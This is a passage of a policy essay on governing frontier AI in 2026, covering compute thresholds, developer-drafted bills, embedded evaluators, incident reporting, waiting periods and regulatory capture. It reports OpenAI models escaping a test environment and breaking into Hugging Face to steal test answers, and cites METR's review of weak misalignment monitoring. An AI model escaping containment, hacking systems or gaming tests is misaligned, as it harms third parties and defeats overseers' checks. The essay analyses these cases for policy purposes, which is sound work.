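A discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the online forum LessWrong, shows the difficulty. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, had guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models initially took about 3×10²⁶ operations, or the work of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he reduced the H100 figure to about 25,000. He now suspects that Anthropic used higher-precision calculations than he had assumed and trained on less data per parameter. He also changed his assumption about how efficiently the chips ran.

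Anthropic said it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The article also reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

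McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. This is some evidence that a company can provide information that leads to stricter rules for itself. But Anthropic also gains from being seen as unusually efficient, and until December it had kept the figures secret, which McCandlish said AI companies generally do for competitive reasons. A law requiring developers to report the figures confidentially would not have depended on Anthropic's decision to publish them.

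Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about what the news means for international agreements. The original post argued that unmonitored groups of chips could become dangerous sooner than many plans assume. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require. If a leading model needed 3×10²⁶ operations and new methods cut that by two-thirds, a developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it.

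Even a run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy 10,000 chips for 29 days at the speed used above. That is more than 600 times the number of chips the 2025 draft would allow outside monitored facilities, so inspectors would still have a large group of chips to look for. But if the required computation fell by two-thirds every year, after four years about 120 of the same chips could do the work in the same time. Belfield warned in 2024 that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his proposals. McCandlish now wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

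## Agreements on frontier models: the part of developers

Chip records can show that a developer is able to train a large model, but not what the model can do. Under an agreement on frontier models, someone would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous, test for them, collect reports of accidents, approve training or release, and judge when the limits can end. Developers know more than governments about all of this, but they also earn money from the models.

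In 2026, the heads of three leading developers published plans for regulating frontier models. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on the main points. They wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single American-led body to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Amodei extended his plan in September and again on 30 November, the day Altman published a new memo. Two days later, *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) pointed out that these appeals had produced no new law or real enforcement.

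### Danger thresholds

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that an outside tester check models above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The developer is the first to see what a model can do. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Outsiders cannot check that belief without access to the models.

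A developer that helps to set a danger threshold could place it just above its own next model, or define danger so narrowly that hardly any model would qualify. Critics made a similar complaint about a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and the news site Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The list omitted automated research, the fourth danger in Amodei's plan.

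Suppose tests suggest a 1% chance that a model will help somebody start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the 50 in the draft. But the developer's lawyers could argue that a 1% chance is not an imminent risk, and a court might agree. The word "imminent" could therefore limit the government's power more than the number does.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Such a limit could require large changes in behaviour, but it would depend on measuring the gap between people and an unreleased system, which only the system's developer, or evaluators the developer admits, could do.

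### Tests and embedded evaluators

Developers already publish long reports on their models' risks. Amodei has admitted the weakness of Anthropic's reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outside specialists with roughly the same continuing access as employees. They would check that a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for competitors and has since begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

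A review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, shows some of what private access can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed, as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

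Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Somebody who read only the public version could have judged the overall risk correctly but overestimated the monitoring. That mistake would become more serious over time, because a model that is safe only because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves. METR's review covers one company that chose to share private material, so it cannot show what evaluators would find at a company that resisted.

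Evaluators also need to be independent of the company that admits them. Anthropic's draft bill would have let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A developer could still have replaced a strict evaluator with a milder one the following year, just as a shipowner can change classification societies. Amodei's June plan would allow testing by a government agency or by private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. A government could go further and assign evaluators to companies, so that no developer could choose its own.

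### Incident reports

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI had the records that showed where the attack came from, so an agency that received reports from both victims and developers might have traced it sooner.

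Outsiders may never hear of an accident that happens entirely inside a company. The company has reasons to keep quiet, since a report could lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter rules. It may also have an honest reason to wait, because a strange result can turn out to be a fault in the test.

The effect of a reporting deadline also depends on when it starts. Anthropic's draft required evaluators who found an imminent danger to tell the US Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator who became alarmed in the first week of a two-month assessment could therefore have waited almost two months to report it. If the 72 hours began with the first serious suspicion, officials would hear sooner but would also receive more false alarms.

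Incident reports are among the easier things for governments to share, because governments do not have to agree on how fast AI should advance to share them. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed American steps towards an incident hotline with China. But a report that explains how a model broke into a network could help somebody repeat the attack, so governments may exchange only summaries.

### Approval and waiting periods

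Amodei's June plan follows the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration. It would let the government block or reverse a frontier model's release if the model failed to meet safety standards. In November he asked for the government to have power over training and internal use as well. The Hugging Face attack shows why, since one of the two models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

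In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports such a power on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He expects bitter disputes over its use, because the science of risk assessment is too undeveloped to settle them. He would still rather have the government make these judgements than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

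American officials already get some models delayed or suspended without a law of this kind. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar abilities. This helps to explain why *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft could have made a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. A new power that officials can use only in extreme cases may be weaker than the vague powers they already have, especially if courts read it as replacing them. But officials can also use vague powers to favour one company over another.

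Amodei also wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement or understanding, which he calls full recursive self-improvement. He suggests that a developer that finishes a significantly more capable model should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Researchers could keep using older models in the meantime, and the wait itself would not stop the company from selling the new one.

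Lifland's group estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait, which would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The group estimates that this will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. All these estimated delays are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts.

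Only the developer knows which model its researchers are using. It could divide one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none was significant enough to trigger the waiting period. Embedded evaluators could check which model was in use and whether an improvement had been divided, if they could read the company's internal usage records and had enough technical knowledge to question its account.

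### When limits end

A waiting period ends on a fixed date, but if a developer may cross a capability threshold only with adequate safeguards, somebody has to decide when those safeguards are adequate. Developers hold much of the evidence for that decision, and the company closest to the threshold gains most from a favourable one.

Experts disagree about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to study how models go wrong. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Because the United States is not that far ahead of China, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would end limits on the most dangerous systems when researchers knew with high confidence how to build them safely. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume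 development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

Lifland therefore gives two reasons for relaxing limits, and developers have an interest in both. A company could exaggerate its progress on safety or the speed of its foreign competitors. Governments can check claims about foreign competitors through their own intelligence agencies, but for claims about safety they depend heavily on what developers and their evaluators report.

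The form of the limit also affects who can judge when to end it. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a particular model. But a cap includes no test for when it is safe to raise it, while a rule requiring proof of safety sets a condition for ending the limit, though people will argue over what counts as proof.

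An international agreement would also need a rule for what happens when governments can't agree. Suppose ten countries decide by consensus. If limits last until all ten vote to lift them, one cautious government can keep them in force indefinitely. If limits expire every two years unless all ten renew them, a leading AI company can end them by persuading only its own government to block renewal. The ozone treaty avoided both problems by letting a large majority adjust its limits after regular expert reviews.

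### Who would decide

Most of the developers' proposals are for American law. In July, Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. It would check frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). The industry would pay for it and the US government would oversee it (ChinaTechNews.com, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*, 2026). Because there would be only one body, a developer could not look for a more lenient one. But the body would depend on a handful of companies for its income and probably for many of its experts.

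An American law would not cover a model that a Chinese company trained and used in China. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In June, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It said the leading labs would have to take part, Scientific American reported. Under the missile agreements, by contrast, governments destroyed weapons they owned.

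*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed that an international body certify countries instead of companies. ICAO and the IMO similarly audit how well governments supervise airlines and ships. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the international body would check whether it did so properly. Certified countries could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell chips to those countries.

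This would give companies no formal say internationally and give countries a strong reason to join. It would also make every country depend on the quality of other countries' regulators, as other governments did when they relied on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. A government whose economy depends on one AI company might supervise it leniently, and an audit of the regulator's procedures could miss this unless the auditors also examined some of the company's models.

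Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's study of Intelsat, suggest that several countries could build advanced AI together. In 2026, MacAskill developed the idea with a plan for dividing votes among the member countries. A private developer might then build the system under contract, as COMSAT managed Intelsat's satellites. The developer would know far more than the governments about what the system could do, and would have a reason to recommend further work for itself. Excluded developers would have good reason to oppose the project, particularly if members also limited what private companies could train.

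The call that Finland and Norway led in September 2026 is less definite. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, but no companies. The leaders want companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing, with enough access for independent evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call does not propose giving this institution the power to stop a developer.

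| Proposal | Level | Who decides | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | National, then international | A government agency could block training, internal use or release | Assess risks, admit evaluators and wait before using new models for research |
| Hassabis | National | An industry-funded body under US government oversight | Pay for the body and submit models to it |
| OpenAI | Standards shared between developers | Not settled | Prove safeguards before crossing each threshold |
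| Trager and colleagues | International | An international body certifies countries | Obey their own country's regulator |
| Hadshar and MacAskill | International | Member governments vote | Might build the system under contract |
| Call led by Finland and Norway | Both | Governments, perhaps with a new UN institution | Write safety protocols and give evaluators access |

The American plans and the international ones depend on each other. Other countries would struggle to verify limits on American companies that American law did not require. But Congress may hesitate to restrict those companies if Chinese competitors face no similar limits. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest in AI regulation when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist. Hassabis has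 also endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen report his argument that safety rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses with many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion and 20% at one earning $50 million. Stigler's theory predicts that established firms will favour this sort of rule.

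Sacks had made a narrower objection to Anthropic's draft bill in October. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But the draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold he thought most of Silicon Valley would eventually cross. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that leading models use about 10²⁷, 100 times the threshold.

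He is right that the threshold could cover more than the largest companies. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. But Anthropic's later disclosure about its training runs showed that his figure of 10²⁷ is too high to cover most of its 2026 models. It would have exempted nearly all of the models that worried Anthropic's staff, unless those were much larger than the ones the company had released.

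Lawmakers could also protect smaller companies by combining the 10²⁵ threshold with a minimum company size. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most businesses that adapt a model for their own use would stay well below that.

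Safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Covering more models for this reason would make the problem of cost worse. A government that accepted the argument could pay for small developers' tests.

Some of Amodei's requests do not fit the charge well. He wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the safety law. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages and agrees with them. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely ask for immunity from lawsuits and a single weak national standard.

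Yet Anthropic's own draft would have overridden some state laws. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thinks it put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety. He notes that Anthropic has long justified building leading models partly by saying this earns it a seat at the table in Washington, where it can argue for strong rules. The draft was weaker than what Anthropic's chief executive was asking for in public, and a company's private draft is unusually good evidence of how it uses such a seat.

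The complaint that large developers should not write their own rules was already familiar when Anthropic's draft AI bill leaked. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) had argued in September that AI needed regulation but that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that officials had wanted to see its ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains.

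Sacks thinks Anthropic's rules would be too hard on small companies, while Hashim thinks they would be too easy on Anthropic. Both could be right about the same bill if it set a low compute threshold, which would make many companies pay for testing, and defined danger so narrowly that the government could rarely stop a leading model.

Public criticism seems to have had some effect. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks later, Amodei asked for wider government powers and more freedom for states. He might have done so anyway, since his September essay already went further than the draft. Outsiders could compare his public position with the company's private one only because somebody leaked the draft.

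### Could developers follow DuPont?

DuPont supported international limits on CFCs when it expected regulation, wanted its competitors to face the same rules and was well placed to sell a substitute. Leading AI developers now have similar reasons to want common rules. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind less cautious competitors.

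Developers also need government support because, as Amodei acknowledges, some ways of coordinating the pace of AI are "legally challenging" without it. Developers might need an exemption from American antitrust law, as IATA's fare conferences did. An exemption could help them slow down safely, but it could also help them keep prices high, so officials would have to make sure it covered only safety.

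The comparison with DuPont is weaker when it comes to the substitute. Limits on CFCs forced refrigerator makers to buy a different chemical, which DuPont could sell them, but limits on frontier models would not force customers to buy anything new. The leading developers might still gain, because they could earn money from each model for longer and spend less on replacing it. Limits could also preserve their lead. Companies trying to catch up would lose that chance, and investors who had paid for rapid growth might lose money.

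Amodei argues that safety can be a competitive advantage. He writes that recruits often choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that competitors take more interest in the practice once they hear why they lost a candidate. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz likes the effect on recruiting but considers even the best current practices badly inadequate, so he doubts that they are worth a faster race. A reputation for safety is also harder to protect than a patented chemical, because competitors can claim to be just as careful and customers can't easily check.

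Developers' incentives depend on what a limit would forbid. A ban on full recursive self-improvement would take no existing product off the market, because AI cannot yet do it. Chemical companies were in a similar position when they supported a ban on weapons they no longer made. A pause of many years would be more like the phase-out of methyl bromide. Its producers had no alternative to sell, and they fought the phase-out. Amodei's position fits this pattern, since he supports the ban and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives other reasons for opposing a pause, including AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Those reasons and Anthropic's commercial interest both favor the same position, so we cannot tell from his statements which matters more. Anthropic's support for a binding rule that held back a model it was ready to sell would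 be better evidence of its motives.
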